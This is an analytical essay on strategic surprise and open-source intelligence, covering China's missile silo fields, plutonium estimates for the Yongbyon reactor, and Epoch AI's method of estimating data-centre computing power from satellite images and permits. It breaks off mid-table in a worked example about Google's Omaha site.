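# Why frontier AI capabilities are less visible to outsiders than missiles or reactors

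## Strategic surprise and the case for open-source warning

A strategic surprise is an important development that catches decision-makers unprepared and forces a major response. According to *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, scholars coined the term during the Cold War because they feared an unexpected nuclear strike. The textbook cases are still military: the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. The term is now used more broadly. In *Strategic Surprise* (2025), an exchange on the website of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Avner Barnea also counts the Berlin Wall, the 1973 oil embargo and President Sadat's 1977 peace initiative, which was good news for Israel.

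A sudden advance in artificial intelligence could also be a strategic surprise. A few companies build the most capable systems, and most of the officials who would have to respond work outside those companies. Without privileged access, they depend on open-source intelligence. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* quotes US intelligence agencies' definition of this as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information". It includes commercial satellite images, permits, company filings and publications, and is unrelated to open-source software. Outside analysts have used these sources to find missile silos and measure reactors. Whether they could also warn of AI developments depends partly on what outsiders can see and partly on why warnings fail, which is an older dispute.

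### Capability and intent

A warning can be about an actor's capabilities or its intentions, and analysts often get one right and the other wrong. In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate reported a massive Syrian deployment but judged that Syria was not heading for war. Azar Gat, the political scientist who answers Barnea in the INSS exchange, credits those reports with the reinforcement of the Golan Heights from 77 tanks to 177. He thinks the Heights would have fallen without that reinforcement, a late warning from an agent in Egypt, and the mobilisation that followed.

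American agencies foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in such detail that Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counts the case as a warning success. Yet the Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* lists the United States, along with Russia, among those surprised by Ukrainian resilience.

Outsiders tend to be able to judge military capability more reliably than intent. Only a few people may know the intent, and it can change overnight. Capability usually requires resources such as troops, fuel and concrete, which leave signatures, the physical or documentary traces by which an outsider can recognise an activity. Ikani also distinguishes strategic warning, which says that an important threat is emerging and calls for action, from tactical warning, which gives the timing, method, perpetrator or target of a particular event. An analyst can give strategic warning for years without ever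 being able to give tactical warning.

### Why the orthodox school expects surprise

The orthodox school holds that nobody can eliminate surprise, mainly because the evidence is ambiguous and people misread or ignore it. Its starting point is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), for which she worked through the 39 volumes of the congressional hearings on the attack. She divided what Washington had known in 1941 into signals, the data that pointed to what actually happened, and noise, the many conflicting reports that pointed to other outcomes. According to History News Network's summary, the main difficulty was telling them apart. Hindsight makes this look easy. Collecting more information therefore won't reliably prevent surprise, because it brings in more noise along with more signals.

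The political scientist Richard Betts turned this into a general argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that ambiguous evidence rules out certainty, that analysts are ambivalent in judging it, and that the reforms governments adopt after each failure weaken over time. His most important claim is that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and much less from analysts' failure to detect the relevant data. If he is right, better information would address only the smaller part of the problem.

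Betts calls many of the sources of error dilemmas rather than faults that someone could repair, and his notes illustrate this with two cases. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers fixed on the latest raw reports and neglected the refined analyses. In October 1973, officials had done the opposite, disregarding raw warning indicators because these contradicted finished intelligence that played down the chance of war. A rule to trust the finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

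False alarms also make later warnings less credible. The Israeli command rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came in May, and Chief of Staff David Elazar, who had expected one, lost his standing to challenge the intelligence officers. He could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

Experienced leaders did not help either. Gat (2024) points out that the Israeli cabinet of 1973, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan above all, had long political and military experience. The most direct evidence for the orthodox view is Gat's count of roughly a dozen cases in the twentieth century in which a state tried to open a war with a surprise attack. He finds that the attempt succeeded every time, regardless of how the victim's intelligence services were structured or reformed.

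That count is somewhat suspect because it can include only attacks that went ahead. *Analysis, War, and Decision* itself cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction looks like a mistake. Successful warnings therefore tend to drop out of the record or enter it as errors. Gat treats warning as a matter of degree, as the Golan example suggests, and does not conclude that it is useless. He advises keeping enough forces ready that a surprise cannot become a catastrophe.

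### The reformist replies

Reformists, whom some authors call revisionists, hold that better collection, organisation or sources can make surprise much rarer. The early challenge was Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), which compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later and attributed the difference to information. In 1942 the Americans had the kind of knowledge of Japanese plans that they had lacked in 1941.

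The Midway story supports him up to a point. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort broke into the Japanese naval code JN-25 after months of intensified work following the attack. They could read only a small portion of the intercepts, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), on a history site named after Rochefort's unit. But by spring the unit was issuing daily assessments of Japanese dispositions, and once its analysts had reconstructed the Japanese grid map of the Pacific, they could identify the target, "AF", as Midway. Partial access to the code was enough because the target was what the American commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, most needed to know.

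However, comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway cannot separate the effect of better information from the effect of greater willingness to act on it, because both had changed. By the time of Midway, the United States had been at war for half a year, and its commanders had good reason to take warnings seriously. Gat also reserves the term "strategic surprise" for the very beginning of a war, so Midway would not qualify.

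Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, answered Levite, who responded in the same issue of *International Studies Quarterly*. The schools take their names from this dispute, in which Levite called his opponents orthodox and Betts called Levite and his allies revisionists. The orthodox school complained that the revisionists were utopian, but revisionists generally defend a more modest position. They trace each surprise to particular failures that someone could have avoided, and they expect a state that learns from them to do better next time, though not to prevent every surprise. The schools are therefore closer than their polemics suggest. They are left with a largely empirical question about how often the decisive information was missing and how often a government had it but failed to use it.

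Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, took up that question by comparing failures with successes across both conventional and terrorist attacks. In a talk reported in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*, he listed the usual diagnoses: a failure to connect the dots, a lack of imagination and an absence of long-range, big-picture intelligence. He doubts all of them. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he finds that warning succeeds when decision-makers receive precise, tactical-level intelligence and are willing to listen and act. At Pearl Harbor the Americans lacked precise intelligence and mishandled what they did have, while at Midway they met both conditions. On this account, Levite is right that information was missing, but Betts is also right that information alone would not have been enough.

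Some recipients of a warning are also more receptive to it than others. In early 2022 the Biden administration accepted its agencies' forecast of a Russian invasion, while the French and German governments remained unconvinced. Ikani traces their doubt largely to the intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier, and notes that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

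Other reformists focus on how intelligence agencies are organised. Zegart (2023), in *I Spy a Problem*, found twenty-three opportunities for the CIA and the FBI to penetrate and possibly stop the plot of 11 September 2001, and argues that they missed every one because of organisational weaknesses. By March 2000 the CIA knew the full names of two future hijackers, and knew that one held a US visa and that the other had already entered the country. Between fifty and sixty CIA officials had access to this information, but for the next year and a half nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI. The FBI began searching for them only nineteen days before the attacks. It assigned the search to one of its fifty-six field offices, which gave it to an agent who had just finished his first year. The two men had been living in San Diego under their own names and were listed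 in the telephone directory.

Money does not seem to be the constraint. Zegart reports that the US intelligence budget rose 49 percent in real terms between 2001 and 2022, but she thinks the agencies still lost ground.

The advantage of reorganisation is harder to establish than reformists sometimes imply. In the INSS exchange, Barnea complains that Israel never made the main changes that inquiries recommended in 1974 and 2003, but he admits that nobody knows what would have happened if it had. The United States, which he holds up as the model, had reformed its intelligence services many times since 1947 and still missed the September 11 plot.

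### Open sources as a remedy

Open-source work appealed to reformers because it seemed to address several of these failures at once. Most obviously, it could supply missing information. When the American CORONA satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, only a superpower could collect such pictures. The pictures changed policy, and CSIS credits the programme with showing that the Soviets had far fewer missiles than Washington had assumed. By 2023, as Zegart describes, anyone could buy images sharp enough to show a manhole cover. Some commercial satellites worked at night or through cloud, others could detect the plume from a nuclear cooling system, and groups of small satellites passed over the same site several times a day. Corporate filings, bills of lading and the positions of ships and aircraft were also available online. Gathering this information had become cheap enough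 for academics and amateurs to do it.

Open material is also easier to share than secrets. An analyst can pass it to another agency, an ally or the public without exposing a source, which removes one of the barriers that Zegart blames for the intelligence failure of 2001. She proposes a separate US agency for open-source work because, she argues, organisations built around secrets will always treat it as second-class. A government that distrusts American intelligence can also check a claim by buying the same satellite image.

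The orthodox objection that leaders may disregard warnings still stands. Commercial images showed the Russian build-up around Ukraine before the invasion. CSIS writes that these images prompted Ukraine to prepare, whereas Barnea writes that Ukraine's leadership disregarded warnings from Washington and London. Both accounts may be partly true, but the case hardly shows that public evidence makes leaders receptive to warnings.

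Open sources also introduce errors. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users named two innocent people as suspects, and the press repeated the names. Companies can also restrict access. During the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by four days, then by two weeks, and finally released them case by case.

Zegart herself acknowledges the deepest limit, which is that images can reveal new Chinese missile silos but not what Chinese leaders intend to do with them. For missiles, then, the division of labour is fairly clear, in that outsiders can assess a good deal about capability, while learning intent still depends largely on spies and intercepts.

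She also describes today's technologies, including AI, as "born open, not classified", in contrast to nuclear technology, which was secret from the start. That is a fair description of AI products on sale, but a much less accurate one of models that companies are not yet selling or will never sell.

### From chips to a released model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. An outsider who wants early warning of what such a model can do has to trace its development, starting with chips and electric power. Developers train models on many thousands of specialised processors in large data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. The buildings, cooling equipment and power connections are bulky and usually need permits, so this stage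 leaves evidence that outsiders can observe, as missiles and reactors do.

The next step is training, in which the chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well on its training data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number of chips a company has limits how much training compute it can use in a given time. Outsiders can't tell from that number how much compute went into any one model, because the same chips may also run experiments or serve customers.

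Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers train a more capable model with the same compute. It consists of ideas and code, so two companies with identical data centres can end up with models of quite different ability.

The finished model is a set of files on the developer's own machines. The developer learns what it can do from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and other trials. Two summary measures are common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Outsiders can calculate either measure only if they can test the model or the developer publishes its results.

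Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. The release lag is the time between a model first working inside the company and its public release. Throughout that time, the model's capabilities can already be changing what the company can do, while outsiders have no product to examine.

An outside analyst can count missile silos, which are part of the weapon system, but data centres are only an input, several steps removed from the AI capability that might cause the surprise. Open-source warning depends on outsiders being able to find the missing information lawfully. With frontier AI, the methods, the finished model, the early test results and the internal use are all inside a private company, and it is an open question whether open-source warning still works there.

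## How outsiders find and measure missile silos and reactors

Analysts who track nuclear weapons from open sources follow a fairly regular procedure. They learn what a facility looks like from a known example, then search satellite images for others like it. They use older images of the same spot to find out when construction began. They look for independent evidence that they have identified the site correctly and, where they can, estimate what it can hold or produce. Finally, they publish the images so that others can check them.

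In 2021 private researchers used this procedure to find the largest expansion of China's nuclear forces seen until then. For reactors, analysts can also estimate output in kilograms. But open-source work has produced at least one wild overestimate, and it has missed some programmes altogether.

### China's silo fields

Outsiders found China's new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) silos, which are underground launch tubes, by spotting the temporary shelters that crews put over them during construction. The shelters are meant both to hide details from satellites and to keep wet concrete from freezing and cracking in the desert winter. Outsiders learned to recognise them at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where silo components lay in view outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* describes the first four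 shelters there as solid, garage-like structures. In early 2021 the crews switched to inflatable domes like those over indoor tennis courts. Each dome covered about 4,000 square metres, making it visible in images too coarse to show a silo hatch.

Decker Eveleth found the first silo field, near Yumen in Gansu province. He was about to become a student at the Middlebury Institute in California, and had already worked with Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons researcher there, on a catalogue of the units in China's missile force. The Pentagon had also given a public hint, reporting three years running that China appeared to be considering silos for a newer missile, the DF-41.

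Lewis and Eveleth, in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, credit the discovery of the Yumen field to images from Planet Labs, which was photographing the whole area almost daily at a resolution of three metres, enough to pick out the shelters. A high-resolution satellite picture covers about 30 square miles and the field covers about 700, so an analyst would have needed more than twenty such pictures and would have had to know where to point the satellite. Eveleth counted 120 shelters, each about three kilometres from the next. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked them in groups of ten to what looked like launch control centres.

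The two also used Planet Labs' archive to date the work. Construction began in March 2020, but most of it took place after February 2021. They first said that all of it came after February 2021, then corrected themselves when they found earlier work they had overlooked. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, *The Washington Post* reported the find on 30 June 2021, about fifteen months after construction began. The public had not known about the field until then.

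Less than four weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington, announced another field near Hami, 380 kilometres to the northwest. Matt Korda, one of its researchers, had spotted it in commercial images. Construction there was at a much earlier stage. The FAS report *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* counted domes over at least 14 silos and soil cleared for another 19. It estimated that the field would eventually have about 110 silos, extrapolating some 70 percent of them from the outline of an almost perfect grid already visible on the ground.

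In mid-August, a US Air Force institute disclosed a third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The institute was an outsider to China but not to the American government. The three fields together have room for about 320 launchers, roughly 90 of them at Ordos.

The published figures differ slightly. The Arms Control Association gives 119 silos at Yumen where the finders gave 120, and Kristensen and Korda (2021) revised the start date of work at Hami from March to February. Errors this small hardly matter for warning. Open-source analysts are at their best when counting large, regularly spaced objects.

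### Checking the identification

Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base analysts say* reports that Chinese commentators in the state-owned *Global Times* suggested the supposed silos might be foundations for wind turbines. Turbines can stand in similar patterns, and some stand near American silos. But the Federation of American Scientists looked at higher-resolution images of Chinese sites with comparable spacing and found that the structures there were much smaller and quite different. It also found no other complexes of inflatable domes on this scale anywhere in China.

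Analysts got better evidence when the crews began removing the shelters. By late 2021 the crews had removed more than 40, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Images showed what appeared to be a hatch on a raised mound underneath, with small auxiliary buildings and an access road wide enough for long vehicles to turn. At Jilantai, where work was further along, earlier images had shown a deep hole six metres wide inside a broader, shallower one. A later image showed what looked like a crew loading a missile. The analysts still wrote "suspected" and "apparent" throughout, and warned themselves against confirmation bias.

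US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, helped confirm the identification. It shared a news story about Hami with the comment that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). If that comment is accurate, the people responsible for responding to Chinese missiles already knew in general terms and the surprise was mostly the public's, which limits what the discovery proves about warning. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) is right about who made the fields public, but US intelligence may have seen them earlier.

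According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon first identified the location and layout of China's three missile silo fields in its annual report in December 2025. Because the fields had been made public earlier, people outside the government had already been able to check its claims about a Chinese build-up for four years. The first public account from a source directly tied to the Chinese state came in a 2026 television documentary, in which a military engineer described building "houses for missiles" in the desert, as Mondo reported in *Kina konačno priznala!*.

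### Silos without a missile count

The images could not show whether the silos held missiles, a problem Lewis and Eveleth raised in their first post. In the late 1970s the United States had planned a "shell game" for its MX missile, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. The layout at Yumen resembled that scheme more than older Chinese missile bases, and China had reportedly built fake silos before. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, while Eveleth was neutral. At the American ratio of 23 shelters to a missile, all 320 silos would have held about 14 missiles.

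The number of warheads was even more uncertain. When the Federation of American Scientists announced the Hami field, it estimated that China had about 185 warheads on its ICBMs. Putting a single-warhead missile in each of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami would raise the total to 415. Putting three warheads on each missile would raise it to more than 875, while leaving the silos empty would add none. The same pictures were therefore consistent with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 700 warheads.

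Outsiders also had to guess the type of missile. Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon wrote that China had likely loaded more than 100 silos at the three fields with missiles of the older DF-31 class. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that his team monitors the fields regularly and has not found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this. He suggests that the claim may rest mainly on human sources or intercepted signals. More than four years after finding the silos, outsiders still depended on a government for the most important fact about them, which was whether they held missiles.

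That dependence extends to estimates of China's whole arsenal. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put it at about 620 warheads. They could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 from public information and visible forces only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their total is not a fully independent check on the Pentagon's. They warn more generally that published estimates build on one another, sometimes without the reader knowing it.

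Analysts also struggle to tell from satellite images whether a weapon works. The Pentagon has mentioned malfunctioning lids on some Chinese silos, which it attributes to corruption in procurement. Kristensen and colleagues think repairs could explain the extra activity that satellites recorded at several silos in 2023 and 2024. An analyst with only the images could just as easily have interpreted the activity as missile loading.

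In May 2026 Reuters published images of a network of military sites in the desert near the Hami silos. LB.ua's *Китай будує стартові майданчики поблизу своїх ядерних ракетних шахт* (2026), a summary of that story, reports more than 80 launch pads and three octagonal compounds. Experts suggested that the pads could serve air defences, electronic warfare units or mobile missiles. The five experts Reuters consulted agreed that the sites could support China's nuclear forces, but stressed that no outsider knew which systems would go there.

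### From a reactor's heat to plutonium

Reactors allow a firmer estimate, because a reactor's heat output is tied to the amount of plutonium it makes. Most natural uranium is uranium-238. When an atom of it absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. The operators can later separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel and make weapons with it. An outsider can estimate yearly production by multiplying three quantities:

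plutonium (kg per year) = thermal power (MW) × operating days per year × grams of plutonium per megawatt-day ÷ 1,000

A megawatt-day is the heat that a one-megawatt reactor gives off in a day. The standard example is the small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, the main source of plutonium for North Korea's weapons. Its usual name, the five-megawatt reactor, refers to its intended electrical output. Estimates of its thermal power, the relevant figure here, usually run from 20 to 25 megawatts.

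Analysts have to estimate the number of operating days from observation. They used to look for steam from the cooling tower. North Korea demolished the tower in 2008, and since then analysts have looked for warm water flowing from the plant into the river. Satellites pass only at intervals and clouds can block their view, so a few weeks of shutdown can go unnoticed. For example, the observations for a given year might suggest 250 days of operation, give or take 50.

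The third quantity, the amount of plutonium produced per megawatt-day of heat, comes from nuclear physics. Releasing one megawatt-day of heat requires the fission of about one gram of uranium-235. Each fission releases between two and three neutrons. One must cause another fission to sustain the reaction, and the graphite, structural materials and uranium-235 absorb some of the others without causing fission. In a reactor of this type, somewhat less than one neutron per fission makes plutonium, which yields about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. The figure falls a little if the fuel stays in for a long time, because some of the new plutonium also fissions. A range of 0.85 to 0.95 is reasonable for fuel that the operators remove early, as they would for weapons.

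To estimate how many weapons a stock of plutonium could make, the analyst also needs to know how much each weapon uses. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kilograms can be enough.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power (MW) | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Operating days | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Plutonium per megawatt-day (g) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
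| Plutonium per year (kg) | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Plutonium per weapon (kg) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Weapons per year | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The outer columns are pessimistic because they assume that every error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the analyst can combine them by adding the squares of the percentages and taking the square root. Power is uncertain by about 11 percent, operating days by 20 percent and the conversion by nearly 6 percent, so the combined uncertainty is about 24 percent. The estimate is roughly 5 kilograms a year, plus or minus 1.2, or about one weapon a year.

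Observing the reactor for more years reduces some of this error. If the analyst counts too many operating days in one year, he may count too few in the next, but a wrong figure for the reactor's power stays wrong every year. Ten such years would yield about 51 kilograms, and the uncertainty would fall to about 14 percent, or 7 kilograms. This isn't an estimate of North Korea's stockpile, because the real reactor has stood idle for long periods.

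Physics makes this possible. North Korea may build better bombs that need less plutonium, but it cannot get much more plutonium out of each megawatt-day in this reactor. Each additional kilogram requires about 1,100 more megawatt-days of heat, which the reactor must release somewhere. Outsiders can use the same conversion rate as the operators, and it will still hold next year.

The method is less precise when analysts know little about how a reactor is running. China is building two much larger reactors at Xiapu. Kristensen and colleagues report that, by some estimates, the two could together yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 55 to 80 weapons at 4 to 6 kilograms each. But China insists that the reactors are civilian, and outsiders have struggled even to establish whether the first one is running properly. Possible steam over a cooling tower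 in October 2023 suggested that it had started. According to a later account, it had been running at low power since the middle of that year, but by early 2026 it was still unclear whether it was supplying electricity. Analysts can use physics to calculate how much plutonium the plant could make at full power, but for now that figure is only an upper limit.

### A wild overestimate

An upper limit of this kind could have prevented a well-known error in open-source nuclear analysis. In 2011 Phillip Karber of Georgetown University suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. His students had collected extensive Chinese material about tunnels the country's missile force had been digging for decades. His figure was 10 to 15 times larger than most estimates, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*.

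The tunnels were real. Even a hostile review, the Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011), called the collection of material impressive but objected to the inferences drawn from it. At one site, the dimensions of the roads ruled out launchers for the DF-31 missile and pointed to a munitions depot. A tunnel is also a poor guide to the number of warheads, because it can hold many, a few or none.

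Karber's evidence on nuclear material was worse. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Lewis traced all of it to a mid-1990s post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Lewis (2009) had already complained that experts at several institutions were tidying up an anonymous commenter's claims about China and presenting them as fact. Several citations can look like independent confirmation when they all rely on one worthless source.

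A rough calculation shows how implausible the figure of 3,000 warheads was. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for Chinese weapons. China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, so the stock in 2011 cannot have been very different. Divided among 3,000 warheads, 2.9 tonnes is less than one kilogram each. Some designs can use highly enriched uranium instead, but after considering China's stocks of both materials, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could have about 1,000 warheads by around 2030.

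Because the work was published openly, other specialists found the flaw quickly. General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, also rejected the high figures in 2012 and put China's arsenal at "several hundred" warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*. But by then the number 3,000 had been in headlines around the world, and many readers presumably never saw the rebuttals.

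### Programmes that outsiders missed

Syria showed that a government can hide even a reactor if it knows what analysts look for. In the early 2000s it began building one with North Korean help near the Euphrates, in the eastern desert. The builders hid the reactor building's characteristic shape inside an outer shell. Instead of using a cooling tower, they planned to draw water from the river through buried pipes. Israel bombed the site in September 2007. Independent analysts identified the building in commercial satellite images only after press reports about the raid led them to search that stretch of river. The American government later released photographs taken inside the building, which were much more persuasive than any overhead image.

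Analysts missed a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon even though they were already watching the site closely. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed a group of American visitors a hall containing what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, was among the visitors and was astonished by how modern the hall looked. North Korea had installed the machines in an existing building after expelling inspectors in April 2009, so the work had taken about a year and a half. Enrichment needs little power compared with a reactor's output and gives off little heat, and from above the hall was just a long building with a new roof. Outsiders learned what was in it because North Korea chose to show them, and they could not tell whether there were other halls elsewhere.

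The Soviet biological weapons programme was even harder to detect, although it employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons needs much the same fermenters and dryers as one that makes vaccines or pesticides, and a dangerous quantity of the product fits in an ordinary room.

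The best public clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He changed his mind only after working in the city in the early 1990s, when his team showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who reached Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been running under the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years.

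### When the method works

These cases suggest that to find and measure a facility, outsiders need a large signature, slow construction and a stable relationship between the facility's size and its output. Having one or two of these helps, but usually isn't enough.

Outsiders can search for a site only if its signature is large. The signature must also be distinctive. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was enormous and Syria's reactor building was not small, but their size did not reveal their purpose. The domes over China's missile silo construction sites were both large and distinctive, as were the regular rows they formed.

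When construction is slow, analysts can miss a site at first and still find it before it is fully operational. Eveleth found the Yumen field about fifteen months after work began, and at the end of 2021 the Federation of American Scientists still thought the fields were many years from being fully operational. North Korea, by contrast, filled its enrichment hall and had it ready for visitors in about fifteen months.

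The hardest condition to meet is a stable conversion from what outsiders can observe to what they want to estimate, and the silos met it only in part. Each silo could launch one missile at a time, so the number of silos set a maximum, but China could decide how many to fill and could change that decision without building more. The amount of plutonium produced per megawatt-day at Yongbyon does not depend on a decision of that kind. The reactor estimate is therefore accurate to within about 25%, while estimates of what the silos would add to China's arsenal ranged from almost nothing to several hundred warheads.

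## Estimating AI computing capacity from satellite images and permits

Outsiders can estimate an AI data centre's output from its heat, as they can a reactor's. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips becomes heat, and operators now pack chips so densely that most put the cooling equipment outside, on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst can estimate the site's electrical power from the size and number of the fans, then use that figure to estimate its computing capacity.

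Epoch AI runs the most detailed public database of AI computing capacity estimated from satellite images and permits. Each step of its method adds some error, and the largest error can come from the step where images don't help.

### Finding a site

Eveleth found the Yumen silos by searching images of the desert, whereas Epoch AI's analysts usually start from text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as the main leads. For example, the analysts first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. They then searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

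Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects the building to the grid together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to recognising these features, written by an image analyst who had also worked on Epoch's database. Most of them are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires images sharper than 30 centimetres. A large hall with only trucks around its edges is probably a warehouse. In hot countries, the substation and some of the cooling equipment may be indoors.

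According to the guide, it may not be feasible to find a data centre from images alone without already knowing where to look, because data centres vary so much and the buildings are so generic. They have no feature as distinctive as the domes over China's silos.

Permits can fill some of the gaps left by satellite images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the address and the owner. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole peak load, so generator capacity can be used to estimate a site's peak power, although this is less reliable at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which may change. Local governments typically put many of these documents online, but practice varies, and for some sites there may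 be none to find.

### From fans to chips

To convert cooling equipment into power, Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The analysts then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

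IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. Cooling capacity exceeds IT power because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The whole facility's power is about 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and about 1.4 times for other operators.

In principle, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch calculates that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

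These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch found larger errors at first and then tuned the model on the same reference data. The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Combining several sources gives better estimates than using the fans alone. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. The range was wider for Colossus, the Memphis site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure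 of 300.

The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking that draw power alongside the AI chips. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch assumes the two overheads together add 74 percent to the chips' own power consumption.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Companies sometimes disclose the type or number, which makes the calculation more reliable. Otherwise, Epoch infers the type from its separate estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. To express the site's capacity in H100-equivalents, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations and divides by the speed of an H100, which is 1,979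 trillion operations per second.

The factor of 1.4 applies only to the power estimate. A wrong guess about the chips adds to it.

### A worked example in Omaha

In an image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, their model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts, within one percent of the model's estimate.

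But Epoch estimates that each building has only 79 megawatts of IT power. Cooling capacity should be somewhat higher than IT power, but not 2.7 times as high. Google may have installed spare towers or may run its towers well below their rating, but the methodology does not explain the gap. The permit therefore confirms the towers' capacity but is much weaker evidence of how much hardware they cool.

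In its update of 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. That average conceals large differences between the buildings:

| Building | In operation from | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
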